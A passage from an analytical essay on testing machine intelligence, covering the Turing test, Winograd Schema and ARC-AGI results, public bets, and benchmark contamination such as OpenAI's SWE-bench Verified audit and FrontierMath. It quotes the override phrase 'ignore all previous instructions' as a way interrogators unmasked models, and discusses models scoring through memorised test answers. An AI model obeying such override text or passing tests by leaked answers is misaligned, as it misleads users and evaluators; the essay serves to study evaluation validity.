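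Last, the maker should say who chose the task, and whether they chose it before or after seeing the system's results. Ideally, someone who wants the machine to fail should choose it. Kasparov had that role in 1997, and his games are still the most convincing part of the evidence. The doubts that lasted were all about human control of the machine, on which the public had to take IBM's word.

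## Tests named in advance: prizes, challenges and bets

Kasparov and IBM had both accepted the rules of chess long before they played. Thinking, common sense and general intelligence have no such rules, so people who disagree about whether machines have these abilities have sometimes agreed on a test first and waited for a machine to pass it. Choosing the test early keeps a machine's maker from picking a task it happens to do well and keeps critics from raising the standard after seeing the result, but it doesn't make a poor test good. Machines have now reached the pass marks of the three best-known tests of this kind, and each time some of the people who knew the test best said that passing it proved less than others had hoped.

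### The Turing test

In 1950, Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the person after five minutes.

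In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London, where a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human. The organisers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time, because 33% was above the 30% implied by Turing's prediction. But Turing offered that figure as a forecast, not as a criterion for thinking, and an interrogator who cannot tell a machine from a human will be wrong half the time. With only 30 judges, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is also wide, from 17% to 53%.

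Critics objected most to Goostman's character. Its programmers had made it a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who spoke English as a second language, so that judges would forgive its mistakes. A muddled or evasive answer normally counts against the machine. But if a real boy with shaky English would often answer the same way, five minutes of such answers give the judge very little help in telling the two apart.

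Jones and Bergen (2026) set a higher standard in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025. Their interrogators chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. A system that nobody could tell from a human would therefore win 50% of its games. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a paid research platform, and they took turns as interrogator and human witness. They played 1,023 games against three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out keywords in the user's sentences and repeats them back. ELIZA was included to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

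A basic prompt contained instructions to convince the interrogator that the model was human, along with some recent news and facts about the game. The "persona" prompt added a character for the model to play, a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator judged the system to be the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
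|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators chose it over real people much more than half the time. Jones and Bergen had picked the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, but they avoided cherry-picking by then registering their hypotheses and testing the winners in new games. In a later experiment with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. These results refute the claim that no machine can pass for a person in a short typed conversation with an ordinary interrogator.

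Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, and they do not claim to have shown that the models are intelligent. The conversations support this reading. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and the reasons they gave were most often about the witness's style of writing. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Turing had imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry, which intelligence would help a witness answer, but a witness today can seem more human by not knowing something.

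The models needed the persona, so they face the same objection as Goostman. Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks alone cannot win, since the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. This answers the objection only in part. If interrogators judge mostly by style, a slangy teenage persona may beat a real adult who types carefully, and Jones and Bergen admit that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play the part. The researchers also came up with the persona themselves. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

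A better interrogator might also have caught them. Interrogators who typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions" were right most often, but few did this. The study did not recruit experts or let interrogators practise with feedback.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test with right answers, so that the result wouldn't depend on a judge's impression. In his best-known example, the sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", and the question is what is too large. If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. People see this at once, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers.

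*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why the test seemed to resist tricks. The two sentences in a pair differ by a word or two that changes the correct answer, and the examiner picks one of them at random. Any cue that ignores the changed word, such as "choose the nearest noun", gives the same answer to both sentences and so has a 50% chance of being right. The rules also excluded pairs in which the changed word could describe only one of the nouns (women can be pregnant but pills cannot), or usually appears near one of them, as "fast" does with "racecar". A program without common sense should therefore score about 50%, while people should score close to 100%.

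The challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016. Six programs tried 60 pronoun questions drawn from existing texts, and the best scored 58%. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% on 273 sentences from the original collection, and that November another team reached 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people. Both teams took language models already trained on very large amounts of text and trained them further on pronoun questions.

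Kocijan then wrote the history of the test with several other specialists, including Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to create it. They agreed that machines had beaten the test but denied that this showed common sense. Some of the sentences were flawed. Another group found that simple word associations were enough to answer 37 of the 273, such as one about whether a tree or the roof it crashed through has to be "repaired". But a program that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so this flaw cannot explain a score of 90%. When a different study changed the training and the scoring to remove several suspected flaws together, the models' scores fell significantly.

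Kocijan and colleagues put more weight on a mistake in their own reasoning. The designers assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what "it" refers to because people use it for that, but they had no argument that this was the only way. The sentences also covered little of what people mean by common sense, with almost nothing on crafts or on what one person believes about another's beliefs. A hundred sentences are enough to distinguish a score of 50% from one of 95%, but far too few to sample everything an ordinary person knows.

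In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that the Winograd Schema Challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of sentence without any understanding. That April another researcher, Ed Hovy, said it was the sort of problem a smart graduate student could solve with the right resources, as Kocijan later did. Others suggested making programs explain their choices, but the designers saw no clear way to mark the explanations. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) makes the same point about later proposals to require explanations. It also compares the outcome to the Turing test's, since both tests had weaknesses that a machine could exploit without the intended intelligence.

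The argument that machines lacked common sense was strongest for the systems of 2019, which had been trained on the same kind of question as the test. Kocijan and colleagues note that the study with the stricter conditions did not cover newer models that do well without such training. As further evidence that models lacked common sense, they cited the nonsense that language models of the time wrote about everyday matters. Models have improved much since 2022 and readily explain their answers, so a critic would now need new examples.

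### ARC-AGI

In 2019 the software engineer François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, if two systems become equally good at an unfamiliar task, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less experience and built-in knowledge.

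Chollet's test is now called ARC-AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In a three-pair example from Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (2025), the rule is to find the largest rectangle and copy what is inside it. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers should not help. People need about 30 seconds on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

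The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 contest the best score was 53.5%, below the 85% needed for the grand prize. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.5% on 100 unpublished puzzles. Mitchell reports an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle, and o3 used far more computing than the contest allowed. It scored 75.7% when it used about 1/172 as much.

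Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. *ARC-AGI-3* credits o3 and its predecessor o1 with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems of a kind they have not learned. He did not concede that o3 was AGI. It still failed some very easy puzzles, and he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that the reasoning models of early 2026 did well only in subjects they already knew a lot about and where software could check their answers, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of a subject in this way. (That last contrast seems overdrawn, since people also reason better about things they know.)

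The price of o3's answers showed that the test didn't measure intelligence as Chollet had defined it. He had defined it as efficiency, but the score counted only correct answers, so a puzzle solved for $5,000 earned as much as one solved for a cent. Mitchell's group checked whether correct answers reflected the intended concepts by asking o3 and two other models to state the rules they had used on a set of simpler puzzles. When the models' grids were correct, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The rest of the time, the models gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples without using the intended concept. So some of their correct answers came from shortcuts, though apparently fewer than a third.

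The foundation released a second version in March 2025. Its puzzles are of the same kind but require longer chains of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds on average to solve one. The winning team that year scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which covers the results the foundation released on December 4, reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest and that the top team scored 91.25%.

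The third version, from March 2026, consists of small computer games that come with no instructions and no stated goal. To measure efficiency, the foundation divides a good human player's number of moves on each level by the machine's and squares the result, so a machine that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 gets 1%. The best model at release scored 0.5%. The report says that people can solve 100% of the games, but the foundation could keep a game if as few as two of the ten people who tried it finished, so an average member of the public would not score 100%.

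Scores then rose within months, partly because of changes to the scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company let its GPT-5.6 Sol model keep its earlier reasoning and condense old material when a session grew long. The model then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the foundation's standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the same model reached 99.9% with a different scaffold, which the foundation calls a Provider Adapter. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a Provider Adapter, while the best entry in the separate contest scored 72.56%.

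A gap of 37 points for one model means that much of what the standard setup measured was an auxiliary demand, how well a model performs when it loses track of its earlier reasoning. The scores below 1% in March were therefore probably weaker evidence of inability than they seemed. The report had said in advance that a system beats the test when it matches human efficiency, averaged over private games it has never seen. By that standard, the machine that scored 100% has beaten the test. Practice on similar games could still explain the score. The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning without being told it. For the third version, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes such practice less useful.

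### Bets with written terms

People who bet on a claim have to write down what would settle it. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000, with the winnings to go to charity. Under their terms, three judges each interview the machine and three people, spending two hours with each. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human and place at least as high as two of the three people in the judges' rankings.

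The bet's test is much harder than Jones and Bergen's, in which even the long conversations lasted 15 minutes and the interrogator had to split each one between two witnesses. Their result does not settle the bet, which runs to the end of 2029. Nobody can accuse Kapor of inventing the two-hour interviews to avoid paying, because he agreed to them two decades before language models could hold a conversation.

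At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus, who had criticised the headline about OpenAI's robot hand, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. He put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. Some of the tasks have fairly clear outcomes, such as translating mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form a computer can check. Others require a book of Pulitzer quality or a screenplay of Oscar quality, which a panel of judges will have to assess. This is better than arguing over what "creative" means, because the judges have to give an answer, but the loser may still think they got it wrong.

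### Moving the goalposts

People who work on AI have long complained that an achievement stops counting as intelligence once a machine manages it. They call this the AI effect, often summed up in a line attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Critics answer that they have learned something about the test. Revising a test is fair if somebody has found a way to pass it without the ability it was meant to test, but not if the only reason is that a machine passed.

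By this rule, critics were right to dismiss Goostman, because they could explain how the trick worked and Turing had never set the organisers' pass mark. GPT-4.5's pass is harder to judge. The records show that interrogators seldom asked about anything that requires much intelligence, so critics can fairly ask for longer games and better questions, though not deny that the model passed as human. Critics who accepted five-minute chats as a test of thinking until 2025 should also say openly that they have changed their minds. Searle doesn't have to, because he argued in 1980 that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything.

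The revision of the Winograd challenge looks fair too. Hofstadter described the likely way around it eight years before any program passed, and researchers later found some of the flaws he had feared. The designers also had nothing to gain by calling their own test inadequate. But they went beyond the evidence in treating the pass as almost worthless, since nobody had shown how a model could reach 90% on tricks alone.

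The foundation had reasons unrelated to o3 for replacing the first version of ARC-AGI. It had been working on the second since 2022, and a large combination of cheap contest entries could by then score 81% on the first. Later results strengthened the case. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists a network that scored 45% on the first version with only 7 million adjustable weights, thousands of times fewer than a large language model has. A network that small, built for these puzzles, is hardly a general intelligence.

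The policy of releasing new versions as AI improves is harder to defend. *ARC-AGI-3* says the policy is needed because the gap between AI and people is "definitionally a moving target", and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Designers who look for tasks that machines fail will find low scores at release. Those scores prove that some such tasks exist, but they are a poor guide to how machines do on new tasks in general. How long a version lasts is better evidence. The first stood for five years, and a model nearly saturated the third within about six months, at least with a favourable scaffold. The policy is still not unfair, because Chollet made a concession after o3 and has said what would end the series.

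The neurobiologist Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), argues that the deeper cause of such disputes is that evidence alone does not decide whom people call intelligent. When a being they have already decided is not intelligent does something clever, they accept that it happened but call it imitation. One of his examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston whose book of poems appeared in 1773 with a statement from prominent men of the town that she had really written it. Another is research on bees, where he has a professional stake. Bumblebees that had watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar rolled whichever ball was closest rather than just copying what they had seen, but sceptics still put such results down to reflex.

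These cases show that prejudice can distort judgements about intelligence, but not that it explains any particular doubt about a language model. People also make the opposite mistake, as when interrogators took ELIZA for a person. Gilestro accepts that doubt can be honest and that a single revised benchmark may be reasonable. He proposes asking sceptics what result would change their minds. Their answer has to describe a test that somebody could run, apply equally to people and animals, and be fixed before the evidence comes in.

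Kapor's terms meet these conditions for his claim, which was only that no machine would pass the test by 2029. Chollet's condition for AGI nearly meets them, but he would need to say how many people must find a task easy and how long designers must search without success before giving up.

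## Benchmark scores and leaked test questions

Few disputes about machines involve a prize or a bet. The usual evidence is a benchmark score. A developer runs a new model on a few hundred questions and reports that it got, say, 80% of them right. The benchmark's makers already have the answers, so the score matters as an estimate of how the model would do on the many similar questions they could have asked.

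That estimate depends on sampling. If 500 questions are a random sample from a large collection and a model gets 80% of them right, its success rate on the whole collection is probably within 3.5 percentage points of 80%. To draw a conclusion about the ability from that success rate, people also have to agree on what the ability is. Bean and colleagues, whose review of 445 benchmarks was mentioned in the first section, found weaknesses in both steps in many of them. Few developers used statistical tests, so readers often could not tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to luck, and only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling even in part. Many definitions of what the benchmarks measured were contested, and about a fifth of the benchmarks had no definition. These figures are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review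 covered conference papers up to 2024, so it may have missed tests that companies publish themselves.

Training exposure spoils the sampling step even when the questions are excellent. Suppose that a model can solve a share s of all questions of some kind, that it has memorised the answers to a share m of the test, and that it always gets those right. Its score will be

m + (1 − m) × s

A model that can solve 60% of unfamiliar questions and remembers the answers to 30% of the test scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%, the same as a model that can solve 72% and remembers none. A longer test doesn't help distinguish them if the same share of it has leaked. Outsiders can't calculate how much a model can solve from its score unless they know how much of the test it remembers, and they seldom do.

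### Leaks, duplicates and practice

Exposure to a test question is a matter of degree, though the formula treats a leak as all or nothing. The plainest case is a verbatim leak, where the training data contains the question word for word, perhaps with its answer. A semantic duplicate has the same content in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training item as a semantic duplicate when learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In one of its examples, the test task is to write a function that flattens a list of lists into a single list. The training data contained a function that does this by another method and under another name, with hardly a line matching the official answer.

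A model can also have practised on many questions of the same kind without seeing the test questions or their equivalents. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call this task contamination. They argue that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may need reasoning to solve a fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may need only something like muscle memory to solve the next.

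Whether practice counts against a model depends on the claim. A child who has worked through 10,000 word problems can do word problems, so a model's practice doesn't stop it from refuting "machines cannot solve school word problems". Practice is a serious objection if the claim was that machines cannot work out how to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem, because the practiced kind is no longer unfamiliar.

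### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a programming test first released in 2023. Each problem comes from a bug report or request that programmers had already dealt with in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. Software then runs two sets of checks that the model is not shown. The original code fails the checks in the first set, and a correct fix should pass them. The checks in the second set should pass both before and after the change, to show whether the change broke anything else. The model gets credit only if its code passes every check.

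Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three people per problem. In August 2024 it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported their models' scores on it with nearly every major release. Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The remaining failures could come from limits in the models or flaws in the test.

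OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) attributes many failures on the benchmark to faults in the test. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

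In 35.5% of the audited problems, the checks were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that didn't match the original programmer's choices. One problem asked for a tool to read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The checks tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the request, so any solution that used a different name failed at once. In another 18.8%, the checks were too broad and tested for things not in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three bugs together and the checks covered all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

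OpenAI picked these 138 problems because o3 had struggled with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole test. It does mean that at least 82 of the test's 500 problems, or 16.4%, are faulty. If nobody could honestly pass those 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a much higher score would suggest exposure to the answers. The true limit could be higher, because OpenAI described the faulty problems as "extremely difficult or impossible" and a model may sometimes guess the name that a narrow check requires. It could also be lower, because some of the 362 unaudited problems may be faulty too, if o3 passed them only because it had seen the fixes.

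OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, could be passed only by adding an option named "edit_only", which the description did not clearly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to such an option being added to Django around version 4.1. Programmers could also learn this from Django's release notes, but they couldn't work it out from the problem.

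OpenAI looked for exposure more widely by having GPT-5 question other models. GPT-5 was given each problem's identification number, description, official fix and checks. It then had 15 turns to draw out memorized details from GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and could change its approach after each reply. A judging model graded each reply from no contamination to strong contamination. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, a second judge checked the strong cases for leaks, and people read the cases that OpenAI published.

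In the clearest case, GPT-5 prompted Gemini 3 Flash for a problem's full text and fix, giving only the problem's identification number. The problem was that a username check wrongly accepted names ending in a line break. Gemini reproduced details of the description and then the fix, with the correct file and line numbers. The fix changes one symbol in each of two patterns. Although a good programmer could write it from the description, nobody could deduce the description from the identification number. The example for GPT-5.2 is weaker because its prompt contained a hint that nearly revealed the fix, though the model also reproduced a condition about passwords that was not in the hint.

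All three models could reproduce some of the test material, so they had seen at least part of the test. OpenAI gave examples but did not estimate how much of the test each model had memorized, and a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted may not have needed it to solve the problem. OpenAI does report evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, because that exposure gave them details missing from the problem descriptions.

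Faulty checks lower the score and contamination raises it, so the two errors can offset each other and leave a believable score. For example, if 16.4% of the problems are impossible, a model that can solve 90% of fair problems and has seen none of the test scores 0.836 × 0.9, or 75%. A model that can solve only 80% of fair problems but has memorized a quarter of the test, faulty problems included, scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.836 × 0.8, which is also 75%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Using the same questioning method, OpenAI found contamination there too, but less often, and no model could recite a complete fix.

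Other developers went on using the old test. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, averaged over five runs. That is about 470 problems, so the model must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones. To check for memorised answers, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the official fix and estimate the probability that it was memorised, while a simpler program looked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed the flagged problems and scored the models again. At a setting that removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each SWE-bench test Anthropic checked, Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

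Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement. This seems right, since Mythos Preview also led by 24 points on SWE-bench Pro. But the score of 93.9% could still be inflated even if the lead is real. Anthropic said the results were consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder flagged problems. Its filter also looked for solutions that resembled the official fix, so it could have missed cases where the model had memorised only the name of an option, which may be enough to pass a problem with a narrow check.

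### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Getting a model to recite a fix can reveal a verbatim leak, but finding a semantic duplicate requires access to the training data, because there is no exact text to recite. The developers of the language model Olmo 3 publish its training data, and Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of it, consisting of everything from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the much larger body of text used earlier. Software converted each passage and each test question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. A language model then judged whether the passages closest to each question were semantic duplicates.

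Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate. This is not very surprising, since many of the exercises are standard tasks in programming courses. In CodeForces, a set of harder programming contest problems, 76% of the questions had duplicates.

The researchers call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some real duplicates. For CodeForces, that is doubtful. They checked 100 passages for each question, so a judge that wrongly accepted just 1% of them would give about 63% of the questions a false duplicate. On pairs the researchers had labelled by hand, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. A stronger model rechecked whatever the first one flagged, and the 76% depends heavily on how accurate that recheck was. A more reliable figure is 28.4%, the share of CodeForces questions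 whose single closest passage was a duplicate, because errors don't accumulate when only one passage is checked per question.

The usual filters removed few of the duplicates. Most of them look for shared strings of text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-4, for example, looked for matching runs of 50 characters. Spiesberger and colleagues tested filters that several developers had described, along with some standard ones, on the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. The search also showed that about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that Olmo's developers use as a test, was in the training data word for word. The developers have since corrected the mistake.

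To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers gave Olmo 3 extra training on half of a test and then tested it on both halves. Some versions trained on the exact questions and others on newly written semantic duplicates, all with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also gave each version a related test to see whether it had improved more generally. MuSR, the third test here, consists of stories with questions that take several steps of reasoning to answer. The ranges cover different ways of writing the duplicates.

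| Test and extra training | Half it trained on | Unseen half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, none | 66% (whole test) | | 28% |
| MuSR, exact questions | 88% | 87% | 28% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28–30% |
| ZebraLogic, none | 37% (whole test) | | 50% |
| ZebraLogic, exact questions | 48% | 43% | 50% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 28–39% | 28–37% | 49–51% |
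| MBPP, none | 46% (whole test) | | 55% |
| MBPP, exact questions | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55% | 54% | 67% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on stories it had never seen. Extra training on passages that were merely similar to the test questions, without being duplicates, did not have this effect. The researchers call the pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the gains extend to the rest of the same test but not to related tests. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed semantic duplicates of MuSR questions into ordinary training data at the rate they had estimated from MBPP, four in 10,000 for each question. Scores on the unseen half were 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training, for Olmo 3 and two other models. (For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the cleanly trained model got worse.)

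The evidence that the gains stay within one test is weaker. The related test for MuSR was a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing gives about 24%. If the puzzles were too hard for it, a real improvement in reasoning might not have shown. For ZebraLogic, the related test consisted of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles, and about half of the "unseen" puzzles had already leaked into the original training data. Spiesberger and colleagues admit these weaknesses. The gain carried over in the one case where the two tests were much alike. After training on duplicates of MBPP, Olmo 3 improved by nearly 12 points on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises.

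The study gives strong evidence that semantic duplicates are common and can raise scores, but rather weak evidence that the models learn nothing broader from them. According to the paper, these results make benchmark gains "confounded", not "illusory".

### LeakScale and the effect of pure memory

In the Olmo experiments, memory and skill are hard to separate, because a model that trains on worked solutions may learn how to solve such problems. *LeakScale* (Singh, September 2026) removed skill from the experiment. Each of its 2,048 small programming tasks offered four values for one gap in a program. A secret list determined which value was right, and nothing in the task hinted at it, so a model that had not seen the list could only guess, with a 25% chance of being right.

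Singh trained two copies each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Each copy was trained on the secret values for a different half of the tasks, so for every task one copy had been exposed to the answer and the other had not. The trial used Python and the database language SQL. The exposed copies scored between 3.2 and 10.7 points higher. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, between 3.2 and 10.3 points, and was still between 2.8 and 5.6 points after Singh renamed the tables, columns and fields in the data. Rewording a leaked question therefore does not reliably undo the leak.

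The gains Singh reported can only be memory and could never extend to a task the model had not seen, because the answers were arbitrary. Spiesberger and colleagues, however, found gains on unseen stories. The model had no answers to those stories to remember, so it must have learned something about how to handle them.

Neither study gives a number that one could subtract from another model's score. In Singh's study, each secret value appeared 64 times in a short burst of extra training, and Singh warns that the result is not the average effect of leaks scattered over the web. The effect also varied without an obvious pattern. Gemma gained more than Mistral in SQL but less in Python.

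### New questions

A tester who cannot find out which questions were in a model's training data can write new ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8K, the set of school word problems mentioned in the first section. They had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models and called the set GSM1k.

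A lower score on new problems might only mean that the new problems are harder, so the researchers matched the two sets by number of steps and size of the answers. They also showed people four old problems and one new one and paid them to spot the new one. People picked correctly 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

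Some models did worse on the new problems than on the old ones, by up to 8 percentage points. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems' text tended to drop more, which suggests that they had memorised part of it, although the relationship was loose. The leading models of the time hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for this. The developers might have kept the test out of the training data more carefully, or the models might have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They leaned towards the second explanation because all the Mistral models they tested showed signs of exposure except the largest, and a company would be unlikely to clean the data for only one of its models.

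These results are dated, because school arithmetic is no longer hard for the leading models. The method still works, but it is laborious. The researchers discarded about 900 of the 2,108 problems that people wrote for them. The new set also has to stay secret, so the researchers held it back at first and promised to release it by June 2025 or when three unrelated open models had reached 95%.

It takes less work to use questions that somebody else publishes after the model's training data ends. The USA Mathematical Olympiad of 2026, a contest of six proof problems for high-school students, took place on March 21 and 22, after that date for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported a score of 97.6% over ten attempts at each problem, against 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, and leaked questions cannot explain this result. Two of the three models that marked the proofs were Anthropic's and might have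 favoured Mythos Preview, but the third, from Google, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. Mythos Preview could still have practised on olympiad problems from earlier years, which are all over the web. A dated test also rules out leaks only for models whose training data ended before it.

Sometimes a developer can instead estimate how much of a test its model has memorised. BrowseComp questions require facts that are hard to find on the web, and Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on them with search tools. When Anthropic ran the model without tools or reasoning beforehand, it scored 24.0%. Some of those answers were long and contained deduction. Among the short ones, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic thought was a better upper limit on what the model had memorised. Putting 15.1% into the formula for m gives a success rate of about 85% on the remaining questions, so memory would account for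 very little of the score. For MMMU-Pro, a test with many images from textbooks and exams, Anthropic found a large fraction of the images in its training data. It could not estimate how much this affected the score, and left the score out of its report.

### FrontierMath and private questions

Secret questions can stay useful for longer than dated ones if the people who hold them are independent of the people they test. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and that are nearly all private. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and its answer is a number or another object that software can check. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, up from a previous best of about 2%.

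It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch had needed permission from OpenAI to disclose OpenAI's role, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. Epoch conceded that it should have told them more. In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

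Critics pointed out that OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath did not prevent it from doing so. A company can also benefit from a test without training on it, by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. Bean and colleagues describe this effect, in which developers gradually fit their methods to a popular test even when acting in good faith. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, but its customers and rivals had to take its word for that, just as the public had to take IBM's word about Deep Blue.

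If OpenAI's models had benefited from access, they should do better on the problems that OpenAI could see than on those that Epoch held back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main-set problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, a later set of much harder problems, the model solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it could not. Neither difference was statistically significant. The main set had only 53 held-back solutions, so the 10-point gap there has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, which is compatible with no advantage or quite a large one.

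Published work can also help a model solve a problem that has been kept secret. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the paper. Epoch allows models to search the literature, so this was within the rules.

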